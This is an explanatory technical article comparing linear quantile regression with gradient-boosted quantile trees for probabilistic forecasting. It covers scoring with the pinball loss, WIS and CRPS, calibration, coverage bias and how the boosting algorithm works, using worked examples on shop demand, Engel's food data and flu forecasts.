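# Quantile gradient-boosted regression trees for probabilistic forecasting, compared with linear quantile models

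## What a quantile forecast is and how it is scored

A probabilistic forecast gives a range of possible outcomes and their probabilities, while an ordinary forecast gives one best guess. Some forecasters publish a whole probability distribution, and others publish a few quantiles, which are values that the outcome should stay at or below with a stated probability. If a shop's 90% quantile for next week's sales is 120 units, sales should be 120 or fewer about nine times in ten. Epidemiologists, energy forecasters, retailers and banks all use quantile forecasts.

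Two kinds of model can learn such quantiles directly from data. Linear quantile regression, which Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced in 1978, predicts each quantile as a weighted sum of the inputs. Quantile boosting adds up many small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier trees. The trees can fit patterns that a weighted sum misses, but this flexibility doesn't guarantee better forecasts. Comparing the two requires a way to score a set of quantiles rather than a single predicted value.

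### Quantiles, intervals and a shop's order

Write Y for the outcome and x for the inputs known when the forecast is made, such as the price, the week of the year and recent sales. The conditional quantile at level τ is the value q for which the probability that Y ≤ q, given x, equals τ. It moves with the inputs: the 90% quantile for the week before a holiday should be higher than the one for a dull week in February. (Sales come in whole units, so the probability jumps and may skip over τ. The exact definition therefore asks that the probability of Y < q be at most τ and the probability of Y ≤ q at least τ. Sometimes a whole stretch of values qualifies.)

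Two forecast quantiles define a prediction interval. For example, the 10% and 90% quantiles bound the central 80% interval, which should contain the outcome four times in five. In general, the central interval with probability 1−α runs from the α/2 quantile to the 1−α/2 quantile.

A shop that loses $9 on each missed sale and $1 on each leftover unit should order the 90% quantile of demand rather than the average. Operations researchers call this choice of order quantity the newsvendor problem. The standard solution, given by Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026) in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, is to order the quantile of demand at level c_u/(c_u + c_o), where c_u is the cost of each unit short and c_o the cost of each unit over. For this shop the level is 9/10. A shop that loses more on each leftover unit than on each missed sale should order less than the median.

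Sales stop when the shelf is empty, so shop sales records understate demand in the weeks when it was high. This affects any model trained on them. Kumar and Mouchtaki show that more records of the same kind can't fix the problem if past stock levels were never high enough. In their setting with 50 past observations, deliberately overstocking for one of them cut the worst-case excess cost of a standard correction method by about 23.5%, and overstocking for five cut it by about 61%.

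### The pinball loss

The pinball loss grades one quantile forecast q against one outcome y:

$$L_\tau(q,y)=\max\bigl\{\tau\,(y-q),\;(1-\tau)\,(q-y)\bigr\}.$$

Each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast costs τ, and each unit by which it falls short costs 1−τ. If τ = 0.9 and the forecast is 120, sales of 130 give a loss of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and sales of 110 give a loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1. A forecast that is ten units too low is therefore penalized nine times as heavily as one that is ten units too high. Multiplying each loss by $10, the sum of the shop's two unit costs, gives the shop's actual cost, which is $90 for missed sales or $10 for leftovers.

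The lopsided penalty pushes the best forecast to the τ-quantile, and a short derivation shows why. Let F(q) be the probability that the outcome is at or below q. The expected loss is

$$E(q)=\tau\int_q^\infty (y-q)\,dF(y)+(1-\tau)\int_{-\infty}^q (q-y)\,dF(y).$$

Now raise q a little. Outcomes above q, which have probability 1−F(q), get closer, and each saves τ per unit. Outcomes below q, which have probability F(q), get further away, and each costs 1−τ per unit. The slope is therefore

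$$E'(q)=-\tau\,(1-F(q))+(1-\tau)\,F(q)=F(q)-\tau.$$

The slope is negative while F(q) is below τ and positive once F(q) is above it, so the expected loss bottoms out where F(q) = τ. That is the τ-quantile. (The argument needs an outcome with a finite mean.)

Suppose sales are 110 in nine of ten weeks and 130 in the other. Any constant forecast from 110 to 130 has an average loss of 1.8, because all of these values are 90% quantiles of the ten weeks. Lowering the forecast to 105 increases the average loss to 6.3, while raising it to 140 increases the loss to only 2.8.

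Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls a loss "strictly consistent" if only the requested quantity minimises it. In an example where the loss and the forecast don't match, forecasters predict a volatile asset value 100,000 times. One knows the true process and forecasts the mean, while another always forecasts 0.05. The constant forecast has a lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because absolute error (twice the pinball loss at τ = 0.5) rewards forecasting the median, which was far below the mean. Comparisons between trees and linear models can go wrong in the same way whenever the score doesn't match the forecast target.

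Both model families can also use the pinball loss as their training target, which is how they learn quantiles in the first place.

### From one quantile to a whole distribution

Most forecasters issue several quantiles at once and want one number for the lot. The simplest case is a single interval from l to u. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain the interval score, which takes the width of the interval and adds a penalty when the outcome lands outside:

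$$IS_\alpha=(u-l)+\tfrac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0)+\tfrac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0).$$

This is the pinball loss again. Add the pinball losses of the two endpoints, multiply by 2/α, and the interval score comes out exactly.

The weighted interval score (WIS) combines K such intervals with the median m:

$$WIS=\frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\tfrac12\,|y-m|+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tfrac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

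With these weights, WIS equals the average, over all 2K+1 quantile levels, of twice the pinball loss. Suppose the shop's forecast has a 10% quantile of 80, a median of 100 and a 90% quantile of 120, and sales are 130. The three pinball losses are 5, 15 and 9, so WIS is 19.3. A point forecast of 100 would score its absolute error, 30, so the quantile forecast does better by expressing uncertainty. If sales are exactly 100, it does worse, with a WIS of 2.7 against zero for the point forecast.

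Add more and more evenly spaced levels and WIS approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the entire forecast distribution F with the outcome:

$$CRPS=\int_{-\infty}^{y}F(x)^2\,dx+\int_{y}^{\infty}\bigl(1-F(x)\bigr)^2\,dx=2\int_0^1 L_\tau(q_\tau,y)\,d\tau.$$

Bracher and colleagues compared 26 influenza models from the 2016/17 US season and found almost perfect agreement between CRPS and a WIS built from 23 quantiles. These quantiles, which the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub also collected, were the median and the endpoints of eleven intervals with coverage from 10% to 98%. Epidemic forecasters still score with these intervals, for example in *EpiFlow* (2026), a method for forecasting disease from wastewater, and in *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026).

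Published scores can differ in sign, scale and quantile levels, so they are not always directly comparable across studies. Lower is better for all the scores above, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) reports that some of the literature flips the sign. The 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition averaged plain pinball losses over 99 percentiles, which gives half of WIS. Yao and Franklin (2026), in *Convolution Smoothed Quantile Regression for XGBoost*, approximate CRPS from ten levels between 0.05 and 0.95, which leaves the outermost tails unscored.

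WIS is also in the units of the outcome, so large states or best-selling products dominate an average. Ray, Wang and colleagues (2024) therefore also report a relative WIS in their paper on *Flusion*, a system for forecasting influenza admissions. They take the ratio of one model's mean WIS to each other model's on the forecasts both made, take the geometric mean of these ratios, and divide it by the same figure for a simple baseline model. A value below 1 means the model scored better than the baseline.

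### Calibration and sharpness

A forecast's score reflects both its calibration and its sharpness. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match what happens. Sharpness is how narrow the forecast distribution is, and it depends on the forecasts alone. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose that forecasters aim for the sharpest distribution they can get while staying calibrated.

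Forecasters usually check calibration by measuring coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside an interval, or at or below a quantile. A calibrated 80% interval should cover about 80% of outcomes. Coverage is noisy in small samples. Over 100 independent outcomes, the coverage of a calibrated 90% interval will often fall anywhere from 84% to 96%, and it varies even more when outcomes move together, like flu counts in neighbouring states.

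Coverage over all cases measures marginal calibration, and a forecast can pass that test while being wrong in every situation that matters. Imagine that the shop runs a promotion one week in five. Its 90% quantile covers 99% of ordinary weeks and 54% of promotion weeks. Overall coverage is a perfect 90%, and the shelves are empty in nearly half the promotions. Conditional calibration asks for the right frequency within particular kinds of case. (The 2007 paper uses "marginal calibration" for something else, a match between the average forecast distribution and the long-run distribution of outcomes.)

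Gneiting and colleagues illustrated this problem with a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, the simulation draws a number μ from a standard normal distribution, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees μ and issues that second distribution. A climatological forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution, a normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Their 90% intervals covered 90.0% and 90.7% of outcomes, so coverage doesn't distinguish the two forecasters. The ideal forecaster's intervals were narrower, at 3.29 against 4.65, and its CRPS was lower, at 0.56 against 0.78.

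The climatological interval is too wide when μ is near zero, where it covers 98% of outcomes, and badly placed when μ is 2, where it covers about 63%. A third forecaster in the study used a forecast from one of three students, chosen at random each round. One student forecast too high, one too low and one too wide. Every forecast it issued was therefore wrong, but its 90% intervals covered 89.5% of outcomes.

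Evaluators can choose how finely to condition when they check calibration. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, condition on the forecast itself. Of all the weeks when the 90% quantile was 120, for example, 90% should have had sales at or below 120. Evaluators can check this without knowing what the forecaster knew. The requirement is still weak in one respect, because the climatological forecaster meets it. That forecaster would fail a check that conditioned on every input, but with many inputs almost no two weeks are alike, so in practice people check coverage within groups such as promotions, seasons or regions.

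### When the score and the coverage disagree

Bracher and colleagues compared one-week-ahead forecasts for the 2016/17 flu season from two models, KCDE (a kernel density method) and SARIMA (a classical time-series model). SARIMA's 80% intervals covered 88% of outcomes and KCDE's covered 100%, so SARIMA's coverage was closer to the stated 80%. KCDE still had the better (lower) weighted interval score (WIS), 0.25 percentage points against 0.35. The two models' intervals were about equally wide, but SARIMA's penalties for outcomes outside its intervals were much larger.

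*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) evaluates daily forecasts of the 1% quantile of returns on S&P 500 futures from 2008 to the start of 2022. Banks call this quantile value-at-risk. The forecasting methods include HAR, a linear model that uses intraday price movements; GARCH, a standard model of changing volatility; and historical simulation, which takes the 1% quantile of returns over the past 250 trading days.

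| Model | Mean pinball loss | p-value of calibration test | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 4.018 | 0.003 | 0.270 | 1.831 |
| GARCH | 4.089 | 0.006 | 0.148 | 1.638 |
| Historical simulation | 5.114 | 0.321 | 0.077 | 0.543 |

The calibration test rejects every method except the one with the worst score. The last two columns show how this can happen. Dimitriadis and Puke split the mean score into miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Miscalibration is how much the score improves when the forecasts are corrected by a linear quantile regression of the outcomes on the forecasts. Discrimination is how much better the corrected forecasts score than a constant quantile. Uncertainty is the score of that constant, which is 5.579 for every model.

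HAR's forecasts are somewhat off in level but carry a lot of information about which days are dangerous, while historical simulation reacts slowly to a crisis. After recalibration, HAR would score about 3.75 and historical simulation would still be worse at about 5.04, because recalibration can't add information that a forecast lacks. Dimitriadis and Puke argue that banking rules that rely only on calibration tests could label the better model invalid and accept the worse one.

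A forecast can also score well despite poor coverage. The slope of the expected loss, F(q) − τ, is close to zero near the true quantile, so modest errors there raise the loss very little. For a normally distributed outcome, issuing the 85% quantile in place of the 90% quantile raises the expected pinball loss by only about 3%, but the shop would run out of stock 15% of the time instead of the planned 10%.

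Averaging over quantile levels can also hide poor forecasts in the tails. Two of the 26 flu models had comparatively good WIS but exceptionally poor logarithmic scores, because their central forecasts were accurate but their distributions were too narrow. The logarithmic score heavily penalizes a forecast that gives the actual outcome almost no probability. Bracher and colleagues prefer WIS for unpredictable epidemics, but say the logarithmic score may suit cases where a single misguided forecast has severe consequences.

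Coverage alone is even easier to manipulate, since a forecaster can reach 90% by issuing an extremely wide interval in nine weeks out of ten and one that is sure to miss in the tenth. Ray and colleagues report WIS alongside the coverage of their 50% and 95% intervals, which guards against both failures on average. Checking whether coverage is accurate in a particular state or at the peak of the season requires a separate calculation for each.

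## How linear quantile regression works

Linear quantile regression chooses the weights in its weighted sum by minimising the pinball loss on past data. The constant that minimises this loss on a sample is the sample's τ-quantile, and *Regression Quantiles* (Bassett and Koenker, 1978) replaced that constant with a weighted sum. The method is much older for the median. Ruđer Bošković fitted lines by minimising absolute error in the 18th century, and economists recognised in the 1950s that such fits are linear programmes. But Koenker writes in *Quantile regression 40 years on* (2017) that he knows of nobody who thought the other quantiles worth modelling before he and Bassett took them up in the mid-1970s.

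### One set of coefficients per level

With inputs x₁ to x_d, the model for level τ is

$$q_\tau(x)=\beta_0(\tau)+\beta_1(\tau)\,x_1+\dots+\beta_d(\tau)\,x_d.$$

Every coefficient depends on τ. A forecaster who wants 23 quantiles fits 23 separate models, and nothing in the fitting ties them together.

The standard example is Ernst Engel's 19th-century data on the income and food spending of 235 working-class Belgian households. *Quantile Regression*, by Fu and Narasimhan, gives the fitted lines at several quantile levels. The last two columns below show what three of those lines predict for a poorer and a richer household, in francs.

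| Level τ | Intercept | Slope on income | Food spending at income 500 | Food spending at income 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 110.1 | 0.402 | 311 | 713 |
| 0.5 | 81.5 | 0.560 | 362 | 922 |
| 0.9 | 67.4 | 0.686 | 411 | 1,097 |

The slopes differ, so the lines fan out. The central 80% interval is about 100 francs wide for the poorer household and 384 for the richer one. An ordinary regression with a constant error spread would give both households the same width. (The lines also meet if you follow them far enough to the left. Below an income of about 150 francs the 10% line lies above the 90% line, which is impossible for real quantiles. The household at the 10th percentile of income had 504.5 francs, so this happens well away from most of the data.)

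The least-squares line for the same households has a slope of 0.485, noticeably flatter than the median line. In *Quantile Regression in R*, Koenker attributes the difference to two households that spent unusually little on food. The median line is less affected by them because, under the pinball loss, an outcome above the line pulls on it with strength τ and an outcome below with strength 1−τ, regardless of distance. Moving an outcome further out on the same side doesn't change the fit. But an extreme input value can still tilt the line badly.

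To fit the model, write u_i for the amount by which outcome i exceeds the line and v_i for the amount by which it falls short. The problem is then

$$\min_{\beta,u,v}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\tau u_i+(1-\tau)v_i\bigr)\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i=\beta_0+\sum_{j}\beta_j x_{ij}+u_i-v_i,\quad u_i,v_i\ge 0.$$

The cost and the constraints are all linear, so this is a linear programme, and a solver can find its exact minimum without starting guesses or random seeds. There is always a best solution at a corner of the feasible region, which corresponds to a line that passes exactly through p data points, where p = d + 1 is the number of coefficients. For Engel's data p is 2, so a best line runs through one of the 27,495 possible pairs of households. The simplex method moves from corner to corner, lowering the cost as it goes, without trying every pair. Interior-point methods move through the inside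 of the region instead, and Koenker suggests them for problems with more than a few thousand observations.

### Coverage on the training data

The fitted line has close to the right share of training outcomes below it, and the reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose N of the n outcomes lie strictly below the line and Z lie exactly on it. Raise the intercept a little. Each of the N+Z outcomes on or below the line adds 1−τ per unit to the loss, and each of the others saves τ. At the minimum this move can't pay, so

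$$(1-\tau)(N+Z)\ \ge\ \tau\,(n-N-Z),$$

which simplifies to N+Z ≥ τn. Lowering the intercept gives N ≤ τn in the same way. Together,

$$\frac{N}{n}\ \le\ \tau\ \le\ \frac{N+Z}{n}.$$

Unless the data happen to line up, at most p points can lie on the line, so the share strictly below it is within p/n of τ. For Engel's households at τ = 0.9, τn is 211.5, so either 210 or 211 households must lie strictly below the line. Data do sometimes line up, especially when the outcomes are rounded or are small counts. For example, 8 of the 21 points in the Brownlee stack-loss data fall exactly on one plane.

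The same argument applies to any input that marks a group. If the shop's model has a 0/1 input for promotion weeks, we can repeat the argument by moving only that input's coefficient. With 20 promotion weeks and τ = 0.9, at most 18 of them can lie strictly below the fit and at least 18 must lie on or below it. On its training data, a model with that input therefore can't produce the forecast that covers 99% of ordinary weeks and 54% of promotion weeks, but a model without it can.

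All of this holds even if the true quantile is not linear. If the real 90% quantile curves upward and the model is a straight line, about 90% of the training outcomes will still fall below the line, but the line will be too low in some ranges of the input and too high in others.

### Coverage on new data

New outcomes are a different story. Minimising the loss tilts the line toward the particular outcomes in the training set, noise included, and a fresh outcome has different noise. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, worked out how much this costs. For τ above one half and a small ratio of inputs to observations,

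$$\text{coverage}\ \approx\ \tau-\left(\tau-\tfrac12\right)\frac{d}{n}.$$

With ten observations per input, a 90% quantile covers about 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 86% of new outcomes. The shop would then run out in about 14 weeks of every 100 instead of the planned 10. The 10% quantile misses by the same amount in the other direction, so a nominal 80% interval would cover about 72%. The median has no shortfall.

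The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, large n and d, and a truly linear relationship, so the shortfall occurs even when the linear model is correct. The shape of the noise distribution barely matters because it drops out of the formula.

Error in the slopes is the main cause of undercoverage. An estimated slope that is slightly off makes the forecast too low for some inputs and too high for others, and in the upper tail the effects on coverage don't cancel. For example, suppose the noise is normal and a forecast of the 90% quantile is half a standard deviation too low for half the cases and half a standard deviation too high for the rest. Coverage is 78.3% in the first group and 96.3% in the second, which averages to 87.3%, because more outcomes fall just below the 90% quantile than just above it. Error in the intercept can raise or lower coverage, depending on the noise, but Bai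 and colleagues show that in their setting the effect of the slope errors always outweighs it.

This under-coverage is a minor concern on real data with plenty of observations. Bai and colleagues fitted linear 90% quantiles to six data sets. Coverage was almost exactly 90% on three of them, all medical-expenditure surveys with 139 inputs and more than 12,000 training cases each. The lowest coverage was 88.6%, on a crime data set with 100 inputs and 1,599 cases, where the formula gives 87.5%. A neural network with two hidden layers of 512 units covered only 63% on the crime data. When the researchers removed cases from one of the medical surveys to raise d/n, the linear model began to under-cover at a ratio of about 0.1.

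Under-coverage matters most in small samples. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, simulated 300 observations from a linear model and found visible under-coverage with only 15 or 30 inputs. With 90 inputs, outcomes exceeded the predicted 90% quantile more than twice the intended 10% of the time. The formula gives 22% there, though a ratio of 0.3 inputs per observation is high for this approximation. When inputs outnumber observations, the line can pass through every training outcome, and Bai and colleagues show that coverage then falls to around 50% whatever level the forecaster asked for.

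One fix is to fit a higher quantile than the target coverage. Solving the formula for the level shows that a forecaster with d/n = 0.1 who wants 90% coverage should fit the 94.4% quantile. At d/n = 0.2 the required level reaches 100%, so this fix stops working at larger ratios. Gibbs and colleagues instead choose the level by leave-one-out checks, which measure how often each training outcome would fall below a line fitted without it. This adjustment also restored coverage only up to a ratio of 0.1 and fell short at larger ones. Adding a penalty that shrinks the slopes helped at larger ratios. (Shrinking alone, with the level left at 90%, also works but tends to shrink the slopes too much.) They also tried adding a constant to the forecast. Gibbs and colleagues show how to get all n leave-one-out results from the solution of a single linear programme, which avoids n extra fits.

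### How far "linear" stretches

The model has to be linear in its coefficients, but its inputs can be anything the forecaster knows at the time, including transformations of other inputs. The family therefore includes many models that are nonlinear in the original inputs.

**Past values.** Quantile autoregression, which Koenker and Xiao developed in a 2006 paper, uses lagged values of the series as inputs:

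$$q_\tau(y_t)=\alpha_0(\tau)+\alpha_1(\tau)\,y_{t-1}+\dots+\alpha_m(\tau)\,y_{t-m}.$$

Koenker fits a version of it to the monthly interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills from 1971 to 2015. Least squares puts the coefficient on last month's rate at 0.99, which suggests that the rate has almost no tendency to return to an average. The quantile fits put the coefficient below 1 in the lower half of the distribution, so low outcomes drift back toward the average, and above 1 in the upper half. As with Engel's households, the spread of the forecast widens as the rate rises. The model also has the same defect, since lines with different slopes must cross somewhere. Koenker considers the linear version a local approximation at best.

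If the shop thinks a price cut has more effect during a promotion, it can add price × promotion as an input. The price slope in promotion weeks is then the sum of the price and product coefficients. However, a linear model misses any interaction that nobody thought to add. Adding every pairwise product is possible but lowers coverage. Twenty inputs have 190 pairs, so the full model has 210 inputs, and with 2,000 observations the formula above puts the coverage of its 90% quantile at roughly 86%.

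Splines handle curves in a similar way. The forecaster replaces an input with several overlapping bump-shaped functions of it and fits a coefficient to each. Koenker does this with acceleration measurements from a simulated motorcycle crash, using 15 such functions of time. The three fitted quartile curves almost coincide for the first few milliseconds, before the impact, and then spread widely. After 50 milliseconds they run together again, mainly because few measurements are left.

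**Additive quantile models** give every input its own curve:

$$q_\tau(x)=a_0+a_1(x_1)+\dots+a_d(x_d).$$

In *Forecasting Uncertainty in Electricity Smart Meter Data by Boosting Additive Quantile Regression*, Ben Taieb, Huser and colleagues use this form to forecast the half-hourly electricity demand of 3,639 Irish households. The inputs are calendar variables, temperatures and recent demand, including the previous 12 half-hours. They build the model by boosting, but each step adds a straight line or a smooth curve in a single input instead of a tree. A user can plot each a_k against its input to see how that input affects the predicted quantile. Inputs interact only if the modeller adds a surface in two of them. Ben Taieb and colleagues justify this by arguing that higher-order interactions are often weak in practice, though this will be truer of some series than of others.

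Dutot, Zaffran and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive probabilistic forecasting of French electricity spot prices*, show how much judgment goes into such a model. Their model has linear effects for days of the week and curves for inputs such as the availability of French nuclear plants and the square root of the previous day's gas price. They chose the formula using models of the mean and kept it for every quantile level, so they could easily have left out an input that matters only in the tails. They also replaced the pinball loss with a smooth approximation, because earlier work had found the pinball loss statistically inefficient for models of this kind.

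**The lasso** is used when there are too many candidate inputs. It adds λ times the sum of the absolute slopes to the loss, which sets many slopes to exactly zero. The penalty is piecewise linear, like the pinball loss, so the problem remains a linear programme. Dutot and colleagues fit one model per hour of the day on about three years of daily data, and 48 of the inputs are electricity prices from the day before and the week before. By the formula, those 48 alone would lower the coverage of an unpenalised 90% quantile model by nearly two percentage points. The method's weakness is the choice of λ, for which Koenker reports several proposals but no consensus.

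**Quantile regression averaging** uses other models' point forecasts as the inputs. Jakub Nowotarski and Rafał Weron introduced it in 2014 for electricity prices. Given point forecasts f₁ to f_K from K models, the quantile forecast is

$$q_\tau=\beta_0(\tau)+\beta_1(\tau)\,f_1+\dots+\beta_K(\tau)\,f_K.$$

The method estimates the spread from the errors of past point forecasts and ignores any intervals that the K models supply. Those forecasts must be made before the outcomes are known, because fitted values from the training period are too close to the outcomes and would make the intervals too narrow. K is usually small, so d/n is too, but the K forecasts tend to be similar, which makes the individual weights unstable. One variant first condenses the forecasts into a few common factors.

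The method is simple but does well in practice. The top two teams in the price track of the 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition used variants of it. It also makes the comparison between linear models and trees less clear-cut, because one of the K point forecasts can come from a boosted tree model.

### What the simple form buys

A plain linear model with 10 inputs and 23 quantile levels has 11 coefficients per level, or 253 in total. Having so few coefficients to estimate helps most when the series is short or the quantile is far out in the tail, where few outcomes carry information. However, at each level the model can fit only one slope across an input's entire range.

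The forecast also changes smoothly with income. An extra franc of income raises the 90% quantile of food spending by 0.69 francs, whether the household starts at 600 or 1,600. The line continues at the same slope beyond the data. Engel's highest income is around 5,000 francs, and at 6,000 the line puts the 90% quantile of food spending at 4,185 francs. Extrapolating this way is useful when the relationship continues, as with a steady trend in sales, and risky otherwise. Splines with many pieces lose most of this advantage because very little data determines their shape past the last data point.

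An analyst can also read, test and debate the coefficients. Koenker's tutorial gives the median slope for Engel's data with a confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.60, and a test firmly rejects equal slopes at the three quartiles. The 0.69 slope, however, describes how the 90% quantile differs between richer and poorer households, and a particular household might well spend a raise differently. With dozens of correlated inputs, such as the previous day's 24 hourly prices, individual coefficients become much harder to interpret, and the lasso may keep one hour's price and drop an adjacent hour's because of chance variation in the sample.

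## How boosting fits trees to the pinball loss

A linear model has few enough coefficients that a solver can find the exact minimum of the pinball loss. Quantile boosting works with sums of hundreds of small trees, and no practical solver can find the best such sum. The algorithm therefore adds one tree at a time, each chosen to lower the loss a little, without revising the earlier ones. The modeller has to stop it early, because a long enough sum of trees can fit nearly every training outcome, including the noise.

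### Regression trees

A regression tree sorts cases into groups with a series of yes/no questions and gives every case in a group the same forecast. The first question in the shop's tree might be whether the week has a promotion. For promotion weeks the next might be whether the price is below $4, and for the other weeks whether it is December. The final groups are the tree's leaves. If the leaves are R₁ to R_J, with values b₁ to b_J, the forecast is

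$$h(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{J} b_j\,\mathbf 1[x\in R_j].$$

To grow a tree, the software starts with all the cases together, tries thresholds on every input, and keeps the split that gives the largest drop in squared error. For targets r, that drop is

$$\frac{n_L\,n_R}{n_L+n_R}\,(\bar r_L-\bar r_R)^2,$$

where n_L and n_R are the numbers of cases on the two sides and the bars are the average targets. A good split therefore separates cases with very different targets and leaves plenty of cases on both sides. The software then splits each side in the same way until it hits a limit on the depth, the number of leaves or the number of cases per leaf. Each leaf gets the average target of its cases.

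Most of the training time goes into this search. If every case's value is a candidate threshold, the work for the first split grows with the number of cases times the number of inputs. Nespoli and Medici (2020), in *Multivariate Boosted Trees and Applications to Forecasting and Control*, describe the usual shortcut of grouping each input's values into bins and testing only the bin edges. XGBoost, a widely used open-source boosting library, uses at most 256 bins per input by default, so with a million cases it tests at most a few hundred thresholds per input instead of up to a million.

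### Gradient boosting

A single small tree gives crude forecasts, so boosting adds up many trees. In the easiest case to follow, squared error, boosting starts with the average outcome as its forecast, fits a small tree to the errors, and adds that tree's predictions to the forecast. It then fits the next tree to the remaining errors, and so on.

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, extended this to other loss functions. He treated the forecasts for the training cases as separate numbers that could be adjusted freely. For each case, the gradient of the loss is the rate at which the loss changes as the forecast rises, so moving every forecast a little against its gradient lowers the training loss. But a new case, such as a week with a new price, has no gradient to move against. Friedman therefore fit a tree to the negative gradients, so that similar cases move together and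 the tree supplies a move for any new case. With squared error, the negative gradient is the error itself, so the method reduces to the simple recipe.

The tree's splits determine which cases move together. To decide how far they move, Friedman goes back to the original loss and picks, for each leaf, the constant that lowers it most when added to the current forecasts in that leaf:

$$\gamma_j=\arg\min_{\gamma}\sum_{i\in R_j}L\bigl(y_i,\,F(x_i)+\gamma\bigr).$$

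Here F is the current forecast. He worked out this step, the leaf refit, for absolute error, where the best constant is the median of the errors in the leaf. With the pinball loss, the best constant is the τ-quantile of those errors, for the same reason that the τ-quantile was the best constant forecast for a whole sample.

### The algorithm for one quantile

With a learning rate ν between 0 and 1, quantile boosting at level τ goes as follows.

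1. Set the forecast F for every case to the τ-quantile of all the training outcomes.
2. Compute each case's negative gradient, which is τ if its outcome is above the current forecast and τ−1 otherwise.
3. Grow a small regression tree on these values by least squares.
4. Replace each leaf's value with the τ-quantile of the current errors, y − F, in that leaf.
5. Multiply the tree by ν and add it to F.
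6. Go back to step 2, and stop after a chosen number of trees.

Suppose there are 20 cases and a single input x that is either 0 or 1. The ten cases with x = 0 have as outcomes the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the ten with x = 1 have the even numbers from 2 to 20. The target is the 90% quantile. The pinball loss is lowest for any forecast from 9 to 10 in the first group and from 18 to 20 in the second.

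The 18th smallest of the 20 outcomes is 16, so every forecast starts at 16. All ten outcomes with x = 0 are below 16, and each gets a negative gradient of −0.1. Among the ten outcomes with x = 1, 18 and 20 get +0.9 and the other eight get −0.1, including the outcome of exactly 16, which counts as not above the forecast. The average for x = 1 is (1.8 − 0.8)/10 = +0.1. The tree can only split on x, so its two leaves have mean negative gradients of −0.1 and +0.1.

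The refit then sets each leaf's value to the ninth of its ten errors in ascending order. The errors in the x = 0 leaf run from −15 to −6, and the ninth is −7. In the other leaf they run from −14 to +4, and the ninth is +2. (Software that interpolates between neighbouring values will get slightly different numbers.) With a learning rate of 0.1, the forecasts move to 16 − 0.7 = 15.3 and 16 + 0.2 = 16.2, and the mean pinball loss falls from 1.075 to 1.03.

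The second tree has the same gradients as the first because every outcome is still on the same side of its forecast, but the remaining gaps are now 6.3 and 1.8. Each tree closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after m trees the forecasts are 9 + 7 × 0.9^m and 18 − 2 × 0.9^m.

| Trees | Forecast for x = 0 | Forecast for x = 1 | Mean pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 1.075 |
| 1 | 15.3 | 16.2 | 1.030 |
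| 2 | 14.67 | 16.38 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 11.44 | 17.30 | 0.782 |
| 20 | 9.85 | 17.76 | 0.687 |
| 50 | 9.04 | 17.99 | 0.676 |

The loss is approaching 0.675. A learning rate of 1 would have reached that value with the first tree, but this example has no irrelevant inputs and no small, noisy leaves. Large learning rates do worse on realistic data, as Friedman's experiments below show.

### What the gradient throws away

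The negative gradient takes only two values, so a tree fitted to it uses no information about how large the errors are. It does use something helpful, though. If a share p of the cases in some group have outcomes at or below their forecasts, the group's average negative gradient is

$$\tau(1-p)+(\tau-1)\,p=\tau-p.$$

The average negative gradient in a group of cases is the intended coverage minus the actual coverage. The tree search in step 3 is therefore a search for groups in which the current forecast covers too much or too little. In the earlier example, the shop's 90% quantile covers 99% of ordinary weeks and 54% of promotion weeks, so the average negative gradients are −0.09 and +0.36. This large difference makes the promotion input an obvious candidate for the next split.

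Ignoring the sizes of errors makes both the splits and the linear fit robust to outliers, so a single extreme sale can't determine where the trees split.

The drawback is slower learning when several groups are wrong by different amounts. If the example had a third group of ten cases, with outcomes from 0.1 to 1.0, the starting forecast would be 14. All the cases in the first and third groups would lie below it, so they would all get −0.1. Separating these two groups would bring no gain, even though the first needs a forecast of about 9 and the third about 0.9. The gradients would differ between the groups only once their shared forecast had fallen below 10, so that some of the first group's outcomes were above it.

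Forecasts that are too high become harder to correct far out in the upper tail. At τ = 0.9, a group whose forecasts are all far too high has an average negative gradient of only −0.1, while a group whose forecasts are all far too low has +0.9. At τ = 0.99, the averages are −0.01 and +0.99. As a rough calculation, suppose half of the n cases in a group have forecasts that are much too high and the other half have correct ones. The expected gain from separating the halves is n(1−τ)²/4, while an uninformative split into equal halves gains τ(1−τ) on average by chance. The two gains are equal when n = 4τ/(1−τ), which is 36 cases at τ = 0.9 and 396 at τ = 0.99. In practice more cases are needed, because the software tries many splits and the largest chance gain can exceed the gain from the useful split.

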